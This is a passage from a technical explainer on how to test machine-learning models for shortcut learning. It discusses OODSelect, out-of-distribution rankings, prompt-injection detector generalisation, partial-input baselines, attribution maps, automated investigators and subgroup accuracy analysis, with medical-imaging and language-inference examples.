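| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

In Terra Incognita, models learn to recognize animals in photographs from three camera locations and are tested on 6,122 photographs from a fourth. The photographs that OODSelect left out, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, looked like the training photographs. The ones it selected included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. In PACS, where models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on 3,929 sketches, the effect almost disappears. The correlation was only −0.30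 for a subset of 250 sketches and 0.01 for a subset of 750.

The random subsets show that the reversal does not come from using fewer items. Salaudeen and colleagues use the other control to argue that OODSelect did not just collect difficult or mislabeled items, but that control is weaker evidence than it appears. For subsets of up to 1,000 X-rays, the control's correlation is 0.00, probably because nearly every model got those images wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. At 7,500 images it is −0.44. Wrong labels could produce a negative correlation without any shortcut, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. Mislabeling may therefore explain some of the reversal, though probably not all of it.

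The researchers also repeated the analysis using only the models' ranks, so that a few unusual models could not create the pattern. The chest X-ray result held up. But for one of two Camelyon17 hospitals, the ordinary correlation on a subset of 60,000 images was −0.62 while the rank correlation was +0.28, so the evidence of a reversal there is much weaker.

### How much a searched-for subset proves

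With 71,433 images to choose from, a search might find a negative correlation in almost any data. Salaudeen and colleagues answer part of this objection well. If the correlation had existed only by chance among the models used in the search, it should have disappeared in the held-out models, but it did not. It also persisted, though weaker, when the search and the final check used entirely different model families. On PACS, the search found almost nothing, so it does not always succeed.

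However, the researchers checked the subset only on new models, not on new images. OODSelect picks images one at a time and gives no rule for deciding whether the next patient belongs to the group. Medical records only partly described the group. For example, 68 percent of the selected X-rays had a label for "other" pleural conditions (affecting the lining around the lungs), compared with 61 percent of the full set. For other collections, made up of photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the results were inconsistent.

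The size of a subset can also be misleading. In the example of models X and Y, X does worse on 2,000 images. If we add 1,500 of the other images, X gets 2,625 of the 3,500 right and Y gets 2,675, so Y still wins. The reversal would last until we had added 2,000 of them. A search for the largest subset that shows a reversal can therefore return nearly twice as many images as there are misleading ones, and the ratio could be higher if the misleading cue had a stronger effect.

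One public summary of the work is hard to accept. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." That range matches the sizes of the largest subsets, from PACS to chest X-rays, with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 is weak, so the best model on familiar data need not be the worst on such a subset.

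The subsets also depend on the models' training data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models, which had no special training on the familiar data, the correlation on the selected chest X-rays was 0.94. They caution that this does not mean those models are robust. Both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

OODSelect shows that a rising line can hide large reversals, but it does not identify a shortcut or count the patients harmed by one. A group that the tester names in advance, such as "collapsed lung, no drain," gives better evidence because anyone can check it on fresh images. A tester could use a subset that OODSelect found to come up with such a group, but would then need to confirm it on images the search never used. The method also needs hundreds or thousands of models, although the researchers have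 released their subsets for others to use.

### When the new data reward the same shortcut

A more direct check is whether the models that do best on new data also rely least on known shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) made this check for question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage of text. They compared ten models trained on SQuAD, a popular collection of such questions. One shortcut is to choose a phrase near words that also appear in the question.

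The researchers ranked the models by accuracy on SQuAD's own validation questions and on five other collections. They also ranked them by how much accuracy dropped on questions that a shortcut could not solve, averaged over five shortcuts. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.70 means that the rankings agree on about 38 pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means that they agree on about 25, close to what chance would give.

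| Collection | Match with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) | Average drop for a model trained on this collection |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

These τ values come from the paper's correlation chart. Its summary table gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order unchanged.

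Two of the five new sources were much worse than the ordinary in-distribution test at identifying the models that relied on shortcuts. Even a ranking that matches well overall can still be wrong at the top, which matters most to someone choosing a model. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65 percent, while the lowest in the group was 3.61 percent.

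The last column helps explain why testing on a new source can fail to reveal a shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each collection and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA had drops about five times as large as the one trained on SQuAD, and those trained on the other collections also relied on some of the shortcuts. If a shortcut works in both the training data and the new data, relying on it can raise the out-of-distribution score. But a collection can still be useful for testing even if models trained on it learn shortcuts, since TriviaQA had the best match. The researchers suspect that the two worst collections were poor tests because of their unusual formats, since models may have scored higher by coping with the format.

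With only ten models, the smaller differences in τ could be due to chance. Unrelated rankings would produce τ values with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the data do not show that TriviaQA is a better test than SQuAD. SQuAD may also have an advantage, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same validation questions they used for its accuracy ranking. The gap between 0.70 and 0.09 is less likely to be due to chance.

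### Holding out one dataset at a time

Developers who train on several datasets can test a model on a new source without collecting more data. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, they train on all the datasets except one, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each dataset.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, on datasets they had not been trained on. The classifiers use a language model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. For six datasets with an official test split, Fomin compared the accuracy of a classifier trained on other prompts from the same dataset with that of a classifier trained without that dataset. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent. These gaps are approximate because the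 two scores come from different samples of each dataset.

The source of a prompt could reveal its label, much as the hospital did for the pneumonia network. Of the 17 datasets in the test, 11 contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Fomin also examined the 50 features with the most weight in one version of the detector. When a single dataset was left out of training, 14 of them lost at least half their weight or began to count in the opposite direction, so their value as evidence of malice depended on which datasets were used for training.

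Removing all 14 of these features hardly changed the detector's performance, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Datasets with only one kind of prompt don't fully explain it either, because the largest gap was on a dataset whose prompts were half malicious and half harmless.

### Choosing a new source

A new source helps most when the tester knows how often the suspected shortcut agrees with the correct answer there. If q is the share of agreement items at the new source, and x and y are the model's accuracies on agreement and conflict items, then

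new accuracy = q × x + (1 − q) × y.

The original test set gives the same equation with its own share, p, in place of q, so the tester can solve for x and y. For model C, the equations are 0.95 = 0.95x + 0.05y and 0.69 = 0.5x + 0.5y. Their solution is x ≈ 0.98 and y ≈ 0.40, which are the accuracies it had on the two kinds of item.

If q = p, the second equation is the same as the first, and the tester learns nothing about the shortcut from the new source, however different its images look. A small difference between q and p helps little. At q = 0.93, model A would score 95 percent and model B 93 percent, but a test of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. The tester should therefore first measure how closely the cue is linked to the answer in a sample of the new data, and look for a source where that link is much weaker or reversed.

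The two equations also assume that x and y stay the same from one source to the next. But they could change if the new images are blurrier, the patients sicker or the labels worse. So neither a fall in accuracy nor a steady score proves whether the model relies on a shortcut. For example, cleaner labels, which probably explain the better scores in Hanoi, could hide the accuracy lost when a shortcut stops working.

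A high score can still be strong evidence if the shortcut fails often enough at the new source. By the same bound as before, a model that gets 95 percent of images right when q = 0.5 must get at least 90 percent of the conflict items right. This holds even if x and y change. But it applies only to the cue the tester counted, and a model could score well while relying on a different one.

Several new sources are better than one if the tester reports each score separately. Taken alone, Fomin's gaps of 1.2 and 25.4 points would have led to opposite conclusions. Fomin advises choosing datasets that differ in attack type and formatting, because datasets built the same way can make a classifier look more reliable than it will be in use. For a medical model, that could mean using data from hospitals with different scanners, labeling methods and routines, including at least one hospital similar to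 where doctors will use the model.

If developers use data from one new source to choose between models, they need data from another for the final test, because the chosen model may have scored well on the first by chance.

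## Finding the shortcuts a model might be using

A tester has to name a cue before sorting test items into agreement and conflict items, or before editing or removing the cue, so testing begins with a list of cues the model might be using. No method guarantees a complete list. It makes sense to start with the methods that take the least effort, such as reading about how the data was collected, which doesn't require a model.

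### Reviewing how the data were made

Reviewers can ask how items with each label got into the dataset. For a collapsed-lung model, they would ask which hospitals and scanners supplied the positive images, what information the labelers had, and how doctors had already treated the patients. By asking about treatment, they would find chest drains, which a model might detect instead of the collapsed lung.

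SNLI, a standard dataset for training language models, shows how much a review can predict. Each item pairs one sentence, the premise, with another, the hypothesis. The model classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), contradicting it or doing neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For each photo caption, they had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

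Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers often wrote true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal." They made sentences neutral by adding a purpose or a cause, and false by adding "no" or "nobody." The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the sample answers for a caption about two dogs running through a field mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick."

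To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI = log[p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, about 0.33 percent of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.9 percent, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI, its natural log, is about 1. Testers can make the same calculation for any recorded property, such as the scanner model or the time of day.

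Most cues in SNLI were individually rare. The five words most closely tied to contradiction each appeared in at most 3.2 percent of contradictions. Length was a broader cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. PMI also can't distinguish a shortcut from an intended feature. For example, cloudy patches in the lung would have a high PMI with pneumonia because they are a real sign of the disease.

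### Training a model on too little

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of the input, chosen so that it should not be enough to answer the question. If the model does much better than chance, that part contains a cue. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. They also ran the same test on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text.

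| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a word-counting classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses was right on 64 percent of SNLI items but 82 percent of items written by GPT-4. For a classifier based on BERT, the figures were 72 and 88 percent. GPT-4's hypotheses may share the writing patterns of the crowd workers' hypotheses.

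The baseline's most confident answers can help identify the cue it uses, which its score does not show. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a second classifier that used individual words and negation to predict which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model more than 70 percent confident. It was correct on more than 78 percent of new items. The top words for contradiction were "not," "nobody," "no" and "never."

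A tester could black out the lungs in X-rays and train a model on the rest of each image. If the model could still detect collapsed lungs, the tester would look for drains, tubes and text outside the blacked-out area.

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a baseline given only part of the input scores no better than chance, because some cues involve both parts. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. If the three labels are equally common, answering "entailment" for every such hypothesis would be right about 96 percent of the time. A hypothesis-only model can't learn this rule because it isn't given the premise.

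A high baseline score also does not show that a model trained on the full input uses the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into Easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4 percent on Easy items and 72.7 percent on Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

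The gap in accuracy between the Easy and Hard items does not prove that the full-input model relies on the hypothesis alone. A model that compares the two sentences properly would also do well on the Easy items, and the Hard items may be harder for other reasons. If the full-input model had copied the hypothesis-only classifier's answers, it would have scored zero on the Hard items, because that classifier got all of them wrong.

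Removing the premise forces a model to use whatever cues remain, but a model that has the premise may use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) took items that a partial-input baseline got right and rewrote the context so that a different label became correct. Full-input models could use the new context even when the unchanged part strongly suggested the old answer. The study used one type of model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that full-input models may still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data. A partial-input baseline can therefore identify a possible shortcut, but the full-input model still has to be tested to see whether it uses that shortcut.

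### Looking for patterns in the errors

Slice discovery is the search for groups of similar items on which a model does unusually badly. A typical method converts each test item into a list of numbers, often taken from inside a neural network, and groups items with similar numbers. It then picks out the groups with high error rates, and a person or a language model tries to describe what their members have in common. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) cites another approach, which extracts keywords from captions of the images a model got wrong.

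Models A, B and C show why this can work. Conflict items make up 5 percent of the test set and 5 percent of A's 500 errors, but 60 percent of C's 500 errors and all of B's.

It helps to look at missed cases and false alarms separately. C's false alarms would include many healthy lungs with a drain, and a reviewer could easily spot the drain. Its missed cases would include many collapsed lungs without a drain, and people are less likely to notice that something is absent.

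Searching a model's errors can reveal a shortcut only where the shortcut has already failed, so the test set must contain conflict items. A group can also have a high error rate because its images are blurry or mislabeled. A tester who checks 200 unrelated groups at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about ten false alarms. The tester should define the group clearly and confirm the result on new images, as with the subsets that OODSelect finds.

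### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have contributed most to a model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If the map for a collapsed-lung model highlights a chest drain, the model may be using the drain as a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested such methods on models with planted shortcuts. In one task, models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to new images that a model had placed in another age group, and counted the model as relying on the tag if more than 85 percent of its answers switched to "pre-puberty."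 They also trained normal models, for which fewer than 10 percent of the answers switched.

They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match, and two unrelated images score close to 0. All the images in this comparison contained the tag.

| Task | Attribution method | Model relies on the tag | Model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
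| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee arthritis | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breed | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, so a highlighted cue is weak evidence that a model relies on it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on it.

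The maps can also miss a shortcut. A tester who does not know about the tag may look only at images without one, so the maps cannot highlight it. On such images in the bone-age task, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps differed for three of the four methods, but a tester with only one model could not make this comparison. When the planted cue was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

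The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. People who saw only the predictions of a model with a planted shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a median rating of 3. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

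Among people who got a warning, only those using TCAV gave a median rating as low as 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to concepts that the user names, so it can also miss a cue the user doesn't name. When the researchers left the planted cue off the list of concepts, they found no significant difference between the two models' scores for the remaining concepts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But it evaluates them by comparing models that rely on a planted cue with models that do not, and a tester rarely has both kinds to compare.

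### Comparing maps across models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, offer a way to make that comparison for an attribute the tester already suspects, such as the patient's sex. Their method, OSCAR, uses three models:

- the model under test
- a baseline trained for the same task on data where the attribute is roughly balanced across the answers
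- a model trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every image into regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It then uses each region's median rank over the test set to produce one ranking each for the tested model, the baseline and the model that predicts sex. These rankings may be similar because all three models give high attribution to the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore removes the part of the other two rankings that the baseline's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A correlation near 1 means that the tested model and the model that predicts sex rank the same regions higher or lower than the baseline's ranking would predict.

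In one experiment, researchers trained models to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They chose 10,000 training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis in all but 50. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. For photographs of celebrities, where gender predicted hair color, the correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. As the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 40 percent, the correlation fell toward zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs.

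A probe would have helped little here, because it could predict sex from the features of one X-ray network almost as well when the training data were balanced (AUC 0.909) as when they were skewed (AUC 0.924).

Two models can focus on the same region and use different information from it, so a high correlation does not prove reliance. Achara and colleagues also adjusted the network to give less weight to the regions OSCAR had flagged and more to those it linked to the task. In the celebrity photographs, this raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8 to 74.8 percent, while the same adjustment with shuffled maps left it at about 21 percent. On chest X-rays, one network improved from 25.9 to 30.3 percent and another fell from 34.6 to 33.4 percent. The flagged regions clearly mattered in the face photographs, but the evidence for the X-rays is much weaker, perhaps because signs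 of sex are spread across the image.

OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, enough data to train a balanced baseline, and images that line up with one another. It is better suited to testing a suspected shortcut than to finding a new one.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hide and Seek* whether attribution scores change as a model relies more on a shortcut. They added a colored block, one color per class, to the training images at 11 rates from 0 to 100 percent, and trained a classifier at each rate. They then scored how much each classifier relied on ordinary concepts, such as a smile or eyeglasses. Classifiers that depended more on the block should have had lower average scores for these concepts.

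Hide and Seek compared three methods. Its own method, which has the same name, covers the part of an image that shows a concept and records the change in the model's output. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the original using named concepts. The table shows how closely each method's average score followed the decline, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
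| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, three versions | −0.84, 0.71, 0.66 | −0.28, −0.62, −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek gave consistent results, although its developers ran the test themselves. They write in the text that they correlated the scores with accuracy on images without the block, but in the table's caption that they used the gap between that accuracy and accuracy on images with the block.

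Even Hide and Seek did not identify the block, because the block was not on its list of concepts. It showed only that the classifiers were using the listed concepts less, and a tester would need several versions of a model to notice that.

### Automated investigators

Li and colleagues built an agent called SAIA that proposes suspects itself. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and investigates a vision model in four steps:

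1. It proposes an attribute that the model might rely on, for example after looking at the images with the highest scores.
2. It generates new images or edits existing ones to test the idea, such as changing the color of a suit.
3. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of images with and without the attribute, and an image generator produces them.
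4. If the vision model's scores do not separate the two sets clearly enough, the agent revises its explanation and starts again.

Most runs end after two to four rounds. A full run of ten costs about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes.

To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. One gives birds a lower score when there is no beach in the background. GPT-4 compared SAIA's descriptions of the strongest planted reliances with those from three simpler methods and preferred SAIA's 59 to 62 percent of the time, a modest advantage given that 50 percent would mean no preference.

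Ten further models each had two planted attributes. SAIA found both in four of the five models that needed both attributes, but in only one of the five where either was enough. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops looking once it has found one attribute. If so, it could easily miss a second shortcut when either one is enough for the model.

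SAIA also found likely shortcuts in widely used models. CLIP, which matches images with text, relied on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But most of the evidence for SAIA comes from models that follow simple built-in rules, and trained networks may be harder to investigate. The method also depends on an image generator, which may not produce realistic pictures of rare subjects. SAIA did worse when the planted link was unusual, such as an apron detector that favored men. Li and colleagues think the language model's prior associations may have limited the hypotheses it generated.

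### Writing the test plan

Testers list the suspected shortcuts in a written plan before running the targeted tests. For each cue, they explain why its link with the answer might break, whether the model should be allowed to use it at all, and what result would count as failure. A plan for the collapsed-lung model might include these entries, where the limits are only examples.

| Suspected cue | Why the link might break | May the model use it? | Failure |
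|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Emergency patients do not have a drain yet | No | The model finds fewer than 85% of collapsed lungs without a drain |
| Hospital marks | The disease is rarer at the new hospital | No | Swapping the marks changes more than 2% of answers |
| Portable scanner | The hospital starts using portable scanners for healthier patients | No, because doctors already know which scanner they ordered | AUC on portable images alone is below 0.85 |
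| Patient's age | The new hospital treats older patients | Yes, as far as age really predicts the disease | Predicted risk for patients over 70 is more than 3 points above the actual rate |

People who know the field should fill in the third column. The limits in the last column should reflect the harm an error would cause. If the team sets them after seeing the results, it can easily find reasons to accept whatever the model scored.

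Two reviewers who work separately can roughly estimate how many cues they have both missed. Suppose one lists eight cues and the other lists six, with four in common, so they have ten between them. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping would put the total at 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, which leaves two cues missing. The real number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the same obvious cues. Neither is likely to list a cue that people can't see, such as the signs of race that networks detect in chest X-rays. The team should therefore set aside some unused images for testing cues discovered later.

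## Subgroup analysis: splitting the test set by the suspected cue

Once a tester has named a cue, the cheapest check is to measure accuracy separately on agreement and conflict items. It requires only the model's answers and one extra label for each test item. For the collapsed-lung model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Label every image for the cue (drain or no drain).
2. Cross the cue with the correct answer, which gives four cells.
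3. Calculate the model's accuracy in every cell and write the number of images beside it.
4. Report the lowest cell and the gap in accuracy between agreement and conflict items.

Model C, the one with mixed reliance and 95 percent overall accuracy, might produce these results.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 99.1% (4,660 of 4,700) | 30% (90 of 300) |
| Healthy lung | 55% (110 of 200) | 96.7% (4,640 of 4,800) |

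C gets 97.9 percent of the agreement items right and 40 percent of the conflict items, a gap of 58 points. Its accuracy is lowest on collapsed lungs without a drain, where it misses 70 percent of cases. This mistake matters most because those patients still need treatment.

The accuracy gap can mislead if the tester reports it alone, because a model can narrow it by getting worse on the easier items, as Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) warn in *Think Twice*. Accuracy on the items where the cue points to the wrong answer can mislead too. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) presents a test for models that combine text, sound and video. A rule that just reverses the answer suggested by the text gets 94.4 percent of the items with misleading text right. The rule would fail on ordinary items, so a tester should report accuracy on both kinds of item.

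A simple rule can often label the cue in text. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns and write each one as an executable true-or-false rule, so everyone who runs it gets the same labels. For images, the labels usually have to come from people or medical records, and both are sometimes wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the drain labels in the example are wrong. Then 190 agreement items move into the conflict group and 10 conflict items move out, leaving 680 items, 28 percent of which don't belong there. Model B, which always follows the drain, would appear to get 28 percent of the conflict items right instead of none. When conflict items are rare, it is worth having a second person check every one.

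### Why a split by population can miss the shortcut

Many evaluations report accuracy by age, sex and hospital, but accuracy can be equal across these groups even when the model follows a shortcut. If conflict items make up 5 percent of the test set for each sex, model B scores 95 percent for both men and women while getting every conflict item wrong.

A gap appears only if the populations contain different shares of conflict items. If the model has accuracy x on agreement items and y on conflict items in both populations, then

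gap between populations = (difference in the share of conflict items) × (x − y).

Conflict items make up 8 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women, so splitting by sex shrinks model C's 58-point gap to 2.3 points, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains, left and right markers, rulers and scanner models among the cues earlier researchers identified. These cues can occur in images of patients of any age or sex.

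Membership in a population can also be the cue. A tester should then split the test set by both membership and the correct answer, as with the drain, because the errors may be concentrated among the members for whom the stereotype is wrong.

### Waterbirds

The best-known demonstration is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 percent of each kind appeared on the matching background, and 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land.

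If the test set had kept the training set's proportions, the rare cells would have had too few birds to measure accuracy. The researchers therefore put half of the test birds of each kind on each background. To get an average for the original mix, they weighted each cell's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land get a weight of about 1.2 percent, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

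They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 in three ways.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Average accuracy differs by 3.5 points between the first and last rows, and worst-group accuracy differs by 53 points. The standard network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare cells, so measuring each cell's accuracy on the training data would have shown no problem.

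The same paper also uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is gender. Standard training reached 94.8 percent accuracy on average but 41.1 percent in the worst of the four combinations of hair color and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and a score for all men would mix them with the far more numerous dark-haired men.

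Researchers still use these tests. The table shows how more recent image models do on Waterbirds, with results from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) and *A²* (2026). In the zero-shot rows, the model was not trained on Waterbirds and picks whichever text description fits the image better.

| Model | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 74.5% | 51.3% |
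| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 72.4% | 50.9% |
| DINOv2 small, random crops | 70.7% | 32.4% |
| DINOv2 small, whole image | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2 small, center crop | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| DINOv2 giant, center crop | 98.0% | 94.9% |

The largest DINOv2 model nearly closes the gap, partly because the images are cropped. *A²* points out that the birds tend to be in the middle of the picture, so cropping to the center removes much of the misleading background. Zaazou and Thomas developed a training method that reaches more than 90 percent accuracy in the worst group even when the later training data contain no mismatched birds. To teach the model to ignore backgrounds, they used birds and scenes from the same two photo collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds. Their result shows that developers can remove a shortcut they know about, which is easier than avoiding an unknown one.

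The low zero-shot scores don't prove reliance on the background either, since these models may just be poor at telling the two kinds of bird apart. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) gives better evidence of this reliance in CLIP and the original SigLIP. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds changed the models' confidence.

For text, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that the later language model DeBERTa-v3 does much better than BERT on the worst group of MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word such as "never." Newer models have improved on these tests, but the tests are old and their shortcuts are now well known.

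### Splitting by whether a shortcut rule works

Many cues are a matter of degree. In question answering, for example, a model may look for an answer near words from the question, and "near" has no natural cut-off. Mikula and colleagues handle this by splitting the test set according to whether the shortcut would solve each item:

1. Write a rule that gives every item a number, such as the distance in words between the answer and the closest word from the question.
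2. Choose a threshold that separates the items the shortcut can solve from those it cannot.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on each part.
4. Draw 100 random samples of 800 items from each part, and note the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.
5. Report the distance between the two ranges, or zero if they overlap.

If a model scored 88 to 92 percent on one part and 79 to 83 percent on the other, the reported gap would be the 5 points between 83 and 88, although the middles of the ranges are 9 points apart. This measure is cautious, but searching for the threshold that gave the largest gap, as the researchers did, makes it less cautious because some of that gap will be luck. To avoid this, a tester can choose the threshold on half of the data and measure the gap on the other half.

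The subset that the shortcut cannot solve includes items where the shortcut points to a wrong answer and items where it gives no useful hint, so it is broader than a set of conflict items. A model may therefore lose accuracy on this subset only because it has fewer useful cues.

Štefánik and colleagues used this method for the ranking of question-answering models described earlier. Mikula and colleagues applied it to seven cues and found that larger models and those trained on more text tended to rely on the cues less. They also tested methods meant to reduce this reliance, including one aimed at the distance cue. It raised a BERT model's score on new data, NaturalQuestions, by 7.5 points, but the model's gap on that cue grew by 1.1 points. A developer who looked only at the NaturalQuestions score would have concluded that the method had reduced reliance on the cue.

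### How many items each cell needs

A test set of 2,000 items with 5 percent in conflict has only 100 conflict items. The 95 percent margin of error for a measured accuracy a on n items is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For a = 0.4 and n = 100, the margin of error is 9.6 points, so the true conflict accuracy could be from about 30 to 50 percent. The gap between agreement and conflict items is about as uncertain, because nearly all of its error comes from the smaller group. The table shows how many items a tester needs for a given margin of error when accuracy is near 40 percent.

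| Margin | Conflict items needed | Items drawn at random, 5% in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 1,860 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 7,380 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 20,500 |
| ±2 points | 2,305 | 46,100 |

These numbers are for all conflict items together. A tester who wants the same margin for collapsed lungs without a drain needs about as many images in that cell alone.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. X-rays of the same patient are not, so 100 X-rays of 40 patients contain less information than 100 X-rays of 100 patients. Sahoo and colleagues made four images of each bird for their background test, so they calculated the uncertainty by resampling birds instead of individual images.

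The formula is unreliable for small cells when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. If a model gets none of 20 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to 16 percent.

#### Collecting the rare items on purpose

A hospital can find 1,025 conflict items by searching its records instead of labeling 20,500 random images. It can look for patients whose first X-ray showed a collapsed lung before anyone inserted a drain, and for patients whose lung had healed before the drain came out. With a similar number of agreement items, about 2,050 images would be enough. The tester can then estimate overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy in each cell by that cell's share of real patients, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

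They had created extra items for the rare groups in Waterbirds but could not do so for MultiNLI or CelebA. For MultiNLI, they instead pooled the available items and set aside 30 percent for testing rather than the usual 5 percent.

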